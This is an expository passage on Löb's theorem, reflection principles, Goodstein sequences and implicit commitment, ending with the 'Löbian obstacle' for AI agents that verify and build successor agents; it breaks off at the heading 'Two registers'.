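### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the claim that G is unprovable. Henkin asked about the opposite case. Applying the diagonal lemma to Provable(x) gives a sentence H with

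T ⊢ H ↔ □H.

Henkin asked whether H is provable or undecided in T. The reasoning that settled G doesn't answer this. We assume that T is sound. If T proves H, then □H is true, and so is H. If T does not prove H, then □H is false, and so is H. Neither case leads to a contradiction, just as "this sentence is true" can consistently be given either truth value. Henkin didn't ask whether T might refute H. Halbach and Visser suspect he had noticed that T would then prove H unprovable, and so prove Con(T).

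Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula we use for provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that T proves P(n) exactly when n is the code number of a theorem of T. Henkin supplied a simple example. Let t be a term for the code number of the sentence t = t ∨ Provable(t), and let P(x) be the formula x = t ∨ Provable(x). Then P(t) is the sentence with code t, and it is provable because t = t. P(x) still holds only for theorems, because the only sentence that the clause x = t covers is itself a theorem. A similar construction with x ≠ t gives a sentence that T refutes.

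In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that P(x) expresses "provable or equal to t", which is a different claim from "provable" even if it holds of the same numbers. His question about the ordinary formula was still open.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that H is a theorem. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, until the journal's referee suggested a more general statement. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. The general statement is Löb's theorem:

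*If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.*

T proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence above, so T proves H.

### The proof and the Santa Claus sentence

Löb's paper ends with a paradox in ordinary language about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence at all. Let A be "Santa Claus exists", and call the whole sentence X:

*If X is true, then Santa Claus exists.*

Suppose X is true. Then things are as X describes them, so if X is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that X is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

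The argument doesn't use negation, so negation can't be to blame, as it might be with the liar. It uses the T-sentence for X, and by Tarski's theorem no consistent theory containing PA proves every T-sentence of its own language. Löb's proof has the same structure, with "provable" in place of "true". Assume T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Provable(x) → φ, gives the sentence L in line 1 (not the liar sentence). D1, D2 and D3 are the derivability conditions on □.

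| Line | Theorem of T | Reason | Santa Claus argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma | X is "if X is true, Santa Claus exists" |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | line 1, D1 | |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 2, D2 | If X is true, things are as X describes them |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 3, D2 | |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 | We have supposed that X is true |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 4 and 5 | |
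| 7 | □L → φ | line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ | So if X is true, Santa Claus exists |
| 8 | L | lines 1 and 7 | That is X itself |
| 9 | □L | line 8, D1 | So X is true |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 | So Santa Claus exists |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, and we don't use the assumption until line 7. If we suppose that L is provable, we can conclude only that φ is provable, and we need the assumption to conclude φ itself. The informal argument reaches φ without the assumption, which is why it would prove every sentence.

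It may seem odd that a trick with self-reference should have any bearing on a button. But the self-reference in L can be removed. Since φ implies □L → φ, it implies L, so by D1 and D2, T proves □φ → □L. Line 6 is the converse. T therefore proves that □L and □φ are equivalent, and we can replace one by the other in line 1 to get

T ⊢ L ↔ (□φ → φ).

So when φ is SAFE, the arithmetical Santa Claus sentence is provably equivalent to the step that M lacks. This is one case of a general fixed point theorem in provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the theorem as showing that self-reference isn't really necessary.

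T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form

T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

To derive this, call the formula Λ and show that T proves □Λ → Λ. Suppose □Λ and □(□φ → φ). By D3, the second supposition is provable, and by D2 we can combine this with □Λ to get □□φ. Combining □□φ with □(□φ → φ) gives □φ. So T proves □Λ → Λ, and by Löb's theorem it proves Λ. M can therefore prove that if the step for SAFE is provable, then so is SAFE.

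### From the second theorem and back

A shorter proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and consider the theory T + ¬φ, which adds ¬φ to T as an axiom.

1. T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, since it proves ¬φ and T proves □φ → φ.
2. T does not prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, because a contradiction derived from ¬φ is a proof of φ. T can prove this equivalence.
3. So T + ¬φ proves Con(T + ¬φ).
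4. By the second theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second theorem. Let φ be 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. The derivation isn't circular, because the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem doesn't use Gödel's result.

### A model with a proof of something false

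If T does not prove φ, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □φ → φ either. By the completeness theorem, □φ → φ is false in some model of T. In that model φ is false, yet some object c satisfies Proof(c, ⌜φ⌝). This c must be a nonstandard number, like the "proof" of 0 = 1 in a model of PA + ¬Con(PA).

When φ is SAFE and M has no proof of it, M's axioms have a model in which pressing the button is dangerous even though SAFE has a "proof". The engineer dismisses this model because she takes a proof to be a finite list of formulas, but M's first-order axioms cannot rule the model out.

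### Two misreadings

If T is sound, every instance of the schema □φ → φ is true in N. If T proves φ, then φ is true, and if T does not prove φ, then □φ is false and the conditional holds trivially. Löb's theorem is consistent with this, because it restricts only which of these instances T can prove. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true might still feel safe claiming that if PA proves it, it is true. But if PA could prove that claim, it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

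Löb's theorem still allows T to prove some instances of □P → P. For example, T proves 1 + 1 = 2, so it also proves □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2, because a conditional follows from its consequent. The same goes for every other theorem of T. A consistent T proves no other instances, so these don't help us trust an unseen proof.

### Which premises can go

The ten-line proof needs the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions. Löb listed five conditions, but Halbach and Visser point out that three are enough. The diagonal lemma and D1 require only a little arithmetic, and M could hardly reason about programs without it.

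Löb's theorem can fail for a provability formula that lacks D2 or D3. T proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1) for Rosser's formula □ᴿ, so it proves □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. But T does not prove 0 = 1, so Löb's theorem fails for □ᴿ. It also fails for Feferman's formula. According to Halbach and Visser, Visser showed that infinitely many sentences are each equivalent to their own provability in Feferman's sense, although no two of them are provably equivalent to each other. With the ordinary □, all such sentences are theorems and therefore provably equivalent.

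With such formulas, M can prove some instances of the schema that it could not prove before. It can't prove all of them, because no consistent T containing PA has a formula that satisfies D1 and every instance of the schema, whether or not D2 and D3 hold. This result is also a problem for an attempt to avoid Löb's theorem in logics of knowledge and belief.

### Logics for agents who reflect

In the logic of knowledge, Kφ means that an agent knows φ, and in the logic of belief, Bφ means that the agent believes φ. Standard versions of both have conditions similar to the derivability conditions. The agent knows every theorem, knows whatever follows by modus ponens from what it knows, and, if it knows φ, knows that it knows φ. The last condition, called positive introspection, corresponds to D3.

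Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examines what happens when agents can also consider sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". He finds that the standard systems become inconsistent:

- S4, which Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, has positive introspection as an axiom. It also has the axiom Kφ → φ, that whatever is known is true. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem for every φ at once, so the agent knows everything, including contradictions.
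- S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has negative introspection, by which an agent who doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't know φ. Together with Kφ → φ, this implies positive introspection, and the same collapse follows.
- KD45, a standard logic of belief, allows false beliefs but requires consistent ones. That is already too much. If the agent does not believe 0 = 1, then B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 holds trivially, and Löb's theorem gives B(0 = 1).

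A system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief fails for both.

These logics are consistent unless someone adds the self-referential sentences, so it matters a lot whether those sentences belong in them. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like reasoners has to include them, since people understand them. He also points out that logicians already define common knowledge by a self-referential condition, roughly "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". This second argument is weaker, because S5 with common knowledge has models, which shows that a logic can allow one kind of self-reference without allowing every kind.

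His two replacements both drop positive introspection for knowledge and for belief. They also leave out negative introspection, which would bring positive introspection back. Both keep the axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, but they connect belief to knowledge differently. In the first, an agent who believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. The second requires only that such an agent doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ. In both, an agent can therefore know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it.

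Dropping introspection blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem, but in the knowledge half of either logic, a sentence D equivalent to ¬KD ("I do not know this sentence") still leads to a contradiction. The argument is the same one that rules out a formula satisfying both D1 and the whole soundness schema. This version of the paradox of the knower uses only the principle that whatever is known is true and the rule that agents know theorems, and Ahrenbach keeps both.

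One might answer that the diagonal lemma does not supply D, because K is an operator attached to sentences, not a predicate of code numbers. Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that treating knowledge as an operator isn't enough by itself to escape the paradox. Ahrenbach can't easily use this answer anyway, since he wants his agents to be able to consider sentences like D.

The belief half can be satisfied on its own. It requires consistent beliefs that include every theorem and are closed under modus ponens, and Feferman's formula is an arithmetical predicate with these properties. D3 fails for that predicate, just as positive introspection fails in Ahrenbach's logics. This may matter little for people, since we often don't know what we believe. M's case is different because its assistant reports ordinary proofs, for which D3 holds.

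### Proofs of limited length

No physical machine can search through proofs of every length, so Löb's theorem might be a problem only for machines with unlimited resources. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. For any particular k, M can prove □ₖSAFE → SAFE by checking the finitely many strings of at most k characters. If one is a proof of SAFE, then SAFE follows. If none is, M has proved that □ₖSAFE is false, and the conditional holds trivially.

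But the method is useless in practice. With an alphabet of fifty characters, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of a thousand characters. M needs a general argument that covers all bounds without a search, and Critch proves that a version of Löb's theorem applies to such arguments. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If

T ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

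where □_f(k) allows proofs of up to f(k) characters, then there is a number k̂ such that

T ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

Suppose p(k) states that a controller program keeps a valve shut for its first k steps, and suppose M can prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then M can prove that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. A valve that stays shut for a million steps also stays shut for the first thousand, so M can prove that the valve never opens. M can therefore prove in general that these short proofs are reliable only if it can already prove p(k) for every k.

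Critch's proof follows Löb's but also tracks the length of proofs in characters. In place of D2, he uses the fact that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be joined into a proof of ψ whose length is the sum of their lengths plus a constant. In place of D3, he assumes a function ℰ such that whenever φ has a proof of at most k characters, this fact has a proof of at most ℰ(k) characters. Proofs about a particular k must also mention k, which takes about log k characters in binary. The bound f(k) must be large enough to cover these lengths, so for any constants c and M, f(k) must exceed M·ℰ(c log k) once k is large enough. Critch expects ℰ(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical proof systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k. The conclusion starts at k̂ because for small k the combined proofs may not fit within the bound.

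The theorem can also be useful to a designer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch considers a program called FairBotₖ, which can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

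When FairBotₖ plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the claim that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) is true for every k. T can prove this from the program's source code, and the bounded theorem then gives p(k) for all large k. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them either said that both would defect or reached the right answer by an invalid argument. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will run out and both programs will defect.

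FairBot's design satisfies the assumption of Löb's theorem because a proof that FairBot cooperates causes it to cooperate, whereas a proof that the button is safe does not make the button safe.

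## Adding a theory's soundness as an axiom

M's designers believe that T is sound. Since T cannot prove this, they could add it to M's axioms. A reflection principle is any statement that what a theory proves is true, and logicians mostly use four of them, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Con(T) | ¬□(0 = 1) | T does not prove 0 = 1 |
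| Soundness schema, or local reflection | □φ → φ, for each sentence φ | If T proves φ, then φ |
| Uniform reflection | ∀x (Provable(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) | For every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) |
| Global reflection | ∀x (Provable(x) → True(x)) | Everything T proves is true |

The dot in ⌜φ(ẋ)⌝ means that we put the numeral for x into φ before taking the code. Without it, x would be just a letter inside a name, like the quoted p in "'p' is true if and only if p".

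Each principle implies the ones above it. Con(T) is equivalent to the instance of the soundness schema for 0 = 1, and the schema is the special case of uniform reflection in which φ has no free variable. Global reflection requires a truth predicate, and it implies uniform reflection when combined with the T-sentences for that predicate.

The soundness schema is stronger than Con(T). Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, uses the instance for the sentence ¬Con(T), which is □¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T). Its contrapositive is Con(T) → ¬□¬Con(T), so if T is consistent, T does not refute Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is also consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that uniform reflection is stronger still.

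### One level up

Let T+1 be T with T's soundness schema added as axioms. A program can list these axioms, so T+1 is a theory. If M reasons in T+1 and its assistant reasons in T, M can act on the assistant's message, because □SAFE → SAFE is one of M's axioms. T+1 also proves Con(T).

The problem returns if the assistant also reasons in T+1. T+1 contains PA, so by Löb's theorem it proves "if T+1 proves SAFE, then SAFE" only if it proves SAFE. The designers could move M to T+2, which adds the soundness schema for T+1, but then M could not trust an assistant that used T+2.

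We might try to take all these steps at once. The diagonal lemma lets us describe a theory S that consists of T and the soundness schema for S itself. But S then proves "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

Adding the soundness schema for T is safe if T is sound, because every instance is then true, but consistency alone isn't always enough. For example, the theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves that U proves 0 = 1, so adding the soundness schema for U to U lets us derive 0 = 1.

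### Proving soundness from axioms about truth

The designers could also try to derive the soundness of PA from something more basic. If they add the symbol True to PA, with Tarski's clauses as axioms and induction for formulas that contain True, they can carry out the engineer's argument for PA in the larger theory. That theory therefore proves global reflection for PA, which implies the soundness schema and Con(PA).

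This connects Gödel's second theorem with Tarski's. Suppose PA already had a formula that provably obeyed all of Tarski's clauses. PA has induction for every formula of its own language, so it could carry out the argument without new axioms and prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA therefore has no such formula if PA is consistent.

Heck's point was that without induction for the new symbol, the larger theory proves nothing new about arithmetic. This is still true if we add an axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) describes this axiom as effectively the most one can add without proving anything new about arithmetic. M could therefore know that truth obeys Tarski's clauses and that every axiom of PA is true, and still be unable to conclude that PA's theorems are true.

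However, very little more is needed. In *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction*, Enayat and Pakhomov (2018) consider the claim that an "or" sentence with any finite number of parts is true if and only if at least one part is true. For two parts, this is one of Tarski's clauses, and for a hundred parts we can apply that clause ninety-nine times. But the general claim covers all lengths, including the nonstandard ones in nonstandard models. Enayat and Pakhomov prove that adding this claim to the truth axioms has the same effect as adding "everything PA proves is true", and the same effect as allowing induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded.

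Experts had found this hard to predict. In 2011 Enayat and Albert Visser circulated a working paper claiming that the sentence about "or" proved nothing new in arithmetic, and two years later Cezary Cieśliński and his students found a gap in the proof. Henryk Kotlarski had claimed in 1986 that bounded induction yields the soundness of PA. Heck and Visser found a serious gap in that proof too, but Mateusz Łełyk later proved the claim.

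These results matter to deflationists. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) describes the worry that if truth has no content of its own, axioms about truth should not prove new theorems about numbers. A deflationist can reply that the new theorems come from induction, which is part of our understanding of number, not of truth. But adding the sentence about "or", which looks like a simple law of truth, has the same effect.

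### Ordinals and Gentzen's proof

After T, T+1, T+2 and so on, we can collect all their axioms into one theory and add that theory's soundness as an axiom. To label the stages, we need the ordinals, which continue past the natural numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. After all of those comes ω·2, and later ω·3, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal after all such towers of ω is ε₀ ("epsilon nought"), the least ordinal β for which ω^β = β.

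Ordinals have no infinite descending sequences. The first step down from ω lands on a natural number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. Every descent from ω therefore ends, but we can't bound its length in advance, because the first step can land on an arbitrarily large number.

We can write every ordinal below ε₀ in exactly one way as a sum of powers of ω, with exponents written the same way. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) gives the example ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. A program can compute which of two such expressions is larger, so we can use their codes to state facts about them in PA. Transfinite induction up to ε₀ is the principle that if a formula holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε₀.

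Gentzen used these ordinals in his 1936 proof that PA is consistent. In a later version, which Rathjen describes, the argument goes as follows:

1. Assign an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA.
2. Define a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal.
3. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. There are none, so PA has no such proof.

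Primitive recursive arithmetic can prove every step of Gentzen's argument except that the descent must end. This weak theory deals with functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. It proves that if no sequence computed in this way descends forever below ε₀, then PA is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA therefore cannot prove that no such sequence exists. Gentzen's proof gives someone who doubts PA different assumptions to consider, but M cannot carry it out while reasoning in PA.

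Gentzen also showed in 1943 that PA proves transfinite induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀, such as ω^ω or ω^(ω^ω). PA does not prove it up to ε₀ itself.

### Goodstein sequences

Reuben Goodstein turned these facts about ordinals into a statement about ordinary numbers. To build the Goodstein sequence for 4, write 4 in base 2, with any exponents in base 2 as well, which gives 2². Replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. This gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Now write 26 in base 3, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue in the same way:

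| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 7²·2 + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The numbers grow for a very long time, but the sequence reaches 0 after 3·2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

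The last column shows why the sequence has to end. Changing the base makes the number larger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, since ω stands for the base both times. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. An endless Goodstein sequence would therefore give an endless descent through the ordinals below ε₀. The same argument works for every starting number, so every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

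Rathjen thinks that Goodstein came very close to a famous result. In 1942 Goodstein submitted a paper claiming that his theorem was unprovable in ordinary number theory. His version of the theorem also allowed the base to grow by more than 1 at a time. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the theorem quantified over all such sequences, which Gentzen's system could not express. Goodstein deleted the claim, but he could have saved it by considering only sequences in which a primitive recursive function gives the bases. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove the theorem even when the base goes up by 1 each time.

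### From every case to the general claim

Let G(m) be the formula stating that the Goodstein sequence for m reaches 0. PA proves G(0), G(1), G(2) and every other case, because the sequence for any particular m starts at some fixed ordinal below ε₀, and PA has transfinite induction up to that ordinal. PA can also verify that this method works for every m, since, as Freund notes, we can formalise Gentzen's 1943 result in PA. So PA proves

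∀m Provable(⌜G(ṁ)⌝),

but it does not prove ∀m G(m).

Suppose a shutdown routine takes a setting m, works through the Goodstein sequence for m and then stops. M, reasoning in PA, can prove that the routine stops for any particular setting we give it. It can also prove that PA has such a proof for each setting. But it cannot prove the general statement that the routine stops for every setting, so if its designers require that proof before M uses the routine, M will never be allowed to use it.

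Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some other formal system could avoid this gap, and Weaver answered that no consistent theory containing PA can. For any such theory T, let A(n) state that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The reasoning behind the simple selector that Artemov dismissed as a fake also shows that T proves every A(n) is provable. If T could always infer a general claim from the provability of every case, it would prove Con(T).

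A stronger theory can close the gap for PA, though. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not check whether uniform reflection is enough, but it is, and the proof is short. One instance of uniform reflection for PA is

∀m (Provable(⌜G(ṁ)⌝) → G(m)).

PA already proves that every case is provable, so ∀m G(m) follows. Freund cites a more general theorem, due to Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, that uniform reflection over PA is equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε₀, the principle behind Goodstein's theorem. Only a small part of uniform reflection is needed. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states that over PA, the termination of all primitive recursive Goodstein sequences is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, meaning that PA proves no false Σ₁ sentence.

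Adding the soundness schema for sentences to PA is not enough to prove ∀m G(m). Each instance of the schema has the form □φ → φ. If PA proves φ, it proves the instance too. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π₁ sentence, and the instance follows from it. So PA with some true Π₁ sentences added proves everything that PA with the schema proves. Freund explains that adding true Π₁ sentences to a theory does not increase its computational strength, meaning the set of computable functions that it can prove always give a value. The function that takes m to the length of its Goodstein sequence grows faster than every function that PA can prove always gives a value, so PA with the schema still cannot prove ∀m G(m). M's designers would therefore do better to add the uniform version.

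Uniform reflection resembles the ω-rule, which allows us to infer ∀x φ(x) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. No program could check a proof with infinitely many premises, but uniform reflection requires only a single finite proof that every premise is provable. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) reports that Ulf Schmerl viewed uniform reflection this way, partly because of Feferman's work on repeated reflection.

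### Repeating the step beyond the finite

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if we keep adding soundness schemas. At stage α + 1 we add the soundness schema for stage α, and at a stage such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, we collect all the axioms from earlier stages. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that the axioms at each stage are about provability at earlier stages, so we need a program that lists the earlier axioms, and therefore one that describes the ordinal. Different programs can describe the same ordinal and lead to different theorems.

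Turing showed that for every true Π₁ sentence π, there is a description of ω + 1 for which the resulting theory proves π. This sounds as if patient reflection could discover any such truth, but the proof depends on a trick. In a simplified version, we describe the axioms of T as follows:

*The axioms of T, and also 0 = 1 if some number is a counterexample to π.*

Since π is true, it has no counterexample, and the description fits exactly the axioms of T. If we add an axiom stating that the theory with this description is consistent, the new theory proves π immediately, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom of the described theory. But we can know that the description fits T only if we already know π. Turing's proof builds this kind of condition into the description of the ordinal.

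Turing conjectured that his method would reach every true sentence of arithmetic, but Feferman refuted this in 1962. We can see why it fails by extending the argument about the soundness schema to every stage. All the theorems of Turing's theories, starting from PA, follow from PA and true Π₁ sentences, so none of these theories proves that every Goodstein sequence ends (∀m G(m)). Feferman then proved that the conjecture holds if we use uniform reflection in place of the schema.

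His proof gave ω^(ω^(ω+1)) as an upper limit on how far we need to go. Pakhomov and colleagues lower this limit considerably. For true Π₃ sentences, for example, a suitable description of ω + 1 is enough, and for true Π₅ sentences a description of ω² + 1. They see the limit as a negative result, since it means we cannot measure the strength of a sentence by the smallest ordinal that leads to it. If we allow only natural descriptions of ordinals, the number of stages does reflect a theory's strength.

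With the right choice of descriptions, a single path can reach all the truths of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying those truths themselves. Feferman stressed that his theorem had limited significance for what we can know.

*Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) shows that adding a truth predicate to PA, with Tarski's clauses and the axiom "everything PA proves is true", gives the same arithmetical theorems as adding ω rounds of uniform reflection. But neither adding a truth predicate nor iterating reflection produces a theory that proves its own soundness. If M's designers choose a natural description of ε₀ and give M the theory at that stage, M can trust assistants at lower stages but not an assistant at its own stage.

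### Does accepting a theory commit us to its soundness?

Many logicians think that the designers already have a reason to add a reflection principle. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is also committed to statements that do not follow from those axioms. Colclough (2024) credits the explicit form of this thesis to a 2015 paper by Walter Dean. The usual examples of such statements are the theory's consistency and soundness. It would be odd to assert every axiom of PA, agree that the rules preserve truth, and then decline to say whether PA proves something false.

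Łełyk and Nicolai give a more exact argument. They propose two conditions on what a person is committed to by accepting a theory:

- Invariance: if we can efficiently convert every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, and a very weak theory can verify this, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first.
- Reflection: if a very weak theory proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then anyone who accepts the theory is committed to ∀x A(x).

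Take any formula φ(x). For each pair of numbers p and n, T proves "if p encodes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", which is Artemov's explicit reflection. Let T′ be T with all these sentences added as axioms. They were already theorems of T, so by invariance, accepting T′ brings no new commitments. But by the reflection condition, anyone who accepts T′ is committed to the instance of uniform reflection for φ, the general claim that for all p and n, if p encodes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n).

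The argument needs both conditions. Invariance holds trivially if people are committed only to what their theory proves. The reflection condition alone adds no new theorems when T, like PA, gets its axioms from a schema. The argument works by applying the reflection condition to the specially made list T′. An opponent could answer that a person who accepts PA because of its axioms' claims about numbers has not thereby accepted a list whose extra entries we chose because of a fact about proofs. This objection seems reasonable, but the opponent then has to explain why two lists with the same theorems, and an easy translation between them, should commit us to different things.

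Dean objects that the thesis rules out positions that seem rational. William Tait identifies finitist mathematics with primitive recursive arithmetic, and Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures what we can see to be true from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Edward Nelson doubted even that exponentiation always gives a value, and worked in still weaker systems. Each regards a particular theory as a natural stopping place. If the thesis is correct, anyone who stops there has overlooked a commitment. A finitist could reply that the soundness of primitive recursive arithmetic is a claim about all finitist proofs at once, and that finitist reasoning does not extend to such claims.

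*The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* looks for a compromise. It argues that accepting a theory commits us to a fixed set of minimal soundness principles, which even people who stop at that theory can accept. This commitment doesn't settle whether to go on to a stronger reflection principle. Brauer (2022) uses the idea of mathematical certainty to defend the thesis for the soundness schema, and maintains that his version avoids the difficulties Dean raises.

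Cieśliński starts from what it is reasonable to believe. He adds a predicate for "believable" and a rule that once we have proved that every φ(n) is believable, we may conclude that ∀x φ(x) is believable. Since T proves every case of "if p encodes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", and theorems are believable, uniform reflection is believable too. A person can then accept it unless there is a reason not to. The rule takes the same step from cases to the general claim as Łełyk and Nicolai's reflection condition, so someone who rejects that condition will probably reject the rule.

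*Reflecting on believability* notes that the T-sentences are too weak to prove Tarski's clauses on their own, but do prove them if we add uniform reflection. For negation, the theory of T-sentences proves each case of the clause, and we can prove that it does, so uniform reflection gives the clause itself. If accepting the T-sentences commits us to uniform reflection, a deflationist can have these general laws without assuming anything more about truth.

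The theory U shows that "accepting" a theory has to mean believing that its axioms are true. By the thesis, a person who accepted U merely because it is consistent would be committed to its soundness and therefore to 0 = 1. This consequence is useful to someone who believes U's axioms, because it exposes a mistake that never leads to a contradiction in U alone.

If the thesis is right, designers who accept T have good grounds for giving M the theory T+1, and then T+2 on the same grounds. Łełyk and Nicolai show that repeated use of their two conditions justifies uniform reflection at every stage below ω², and they conjecture that the justification extends at least as far as ω^ω. But a commitment to a reflection principle is not a proof of it in T, so M can use the principle only once it is among M's axioms. M then reasons in a stronger theory, whose soundness it cannot prove.

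## The Löbian obstacle for agents that build successors

M's assistant only reports theorems, and M decides what to do about them. A successor acts for itself. It may be a separate agent that M builds or a later version of M, created when M rewrites its own code. Weaver explains that this makes the problem harder because, before switching on a successor, M has to accept every judgement the successor might ever act on. With the assistant, M had to accept only one judgement at a time and could check its proof, but it can't check the successor's proofs in advance because the successor hasn't found them yet.

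Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that approves successors much like itself, which approve successors like themselves, and so on. They called such agents tiling agents, because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The pattern has to include the agent's goals, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use "tiling" more broadly, for any properties that agents maintain over time.

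### From "provably good" to "good"

Let T be the theory in which M reasons, and let T′ be the successor's theory. Write Does(b) for "the successor takes action b", Good(b) for "action b meets the standard that the designers have set", and Provable′ for provability in T′. Slightly simplified, the argument of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff runs as follows:

1. M may build the successor only if T proves that everything the successor does will meet the standard: ∀b (Does(b) → Good(b)).
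2. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T′ that the action meets the standard.
3. By reading the successor's program, M can prove in T that the successor obeys this rule: ∀b (Does(b) → Provable′(⌜Good(ḃ)⌝)).
4. To get from line 3 to the sentence in line 1, M needs to prove that every action which is provably good in T′ is good: ∀b (Provable′(⌜Good(ḃ)⌝) → Good(b)).
5. The sentence in line 4 is an instance of uniform reflection for T′. For each particular action, it yields an instance of the soundness schema.
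6. If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves the sentence in line 4 only if it already proves that every possible action is good.

Suppose T′ = T and T proves the sentence in line 4. If ∀b Good(b) is provable, then Good(b) is provable for each action b, so by line 4 every action is good. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that if ∀b Good(b) is provable, then ∀b Good(b). By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves ∀b Good(b). But if M could prove that, it could let the successor act at random. When some of the available actions are bad, a sound T can't prove ∀b Good(b), so it can't prove line 4 either, and M can't complete the argument.

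By this argument, M can approve only successors that reason in a strictly weaker theory, a limit called the Löbian obstacle. M cannot approve any other successor, even a perfect copy of itself or one whose program it has verified line by line.

### Two registers

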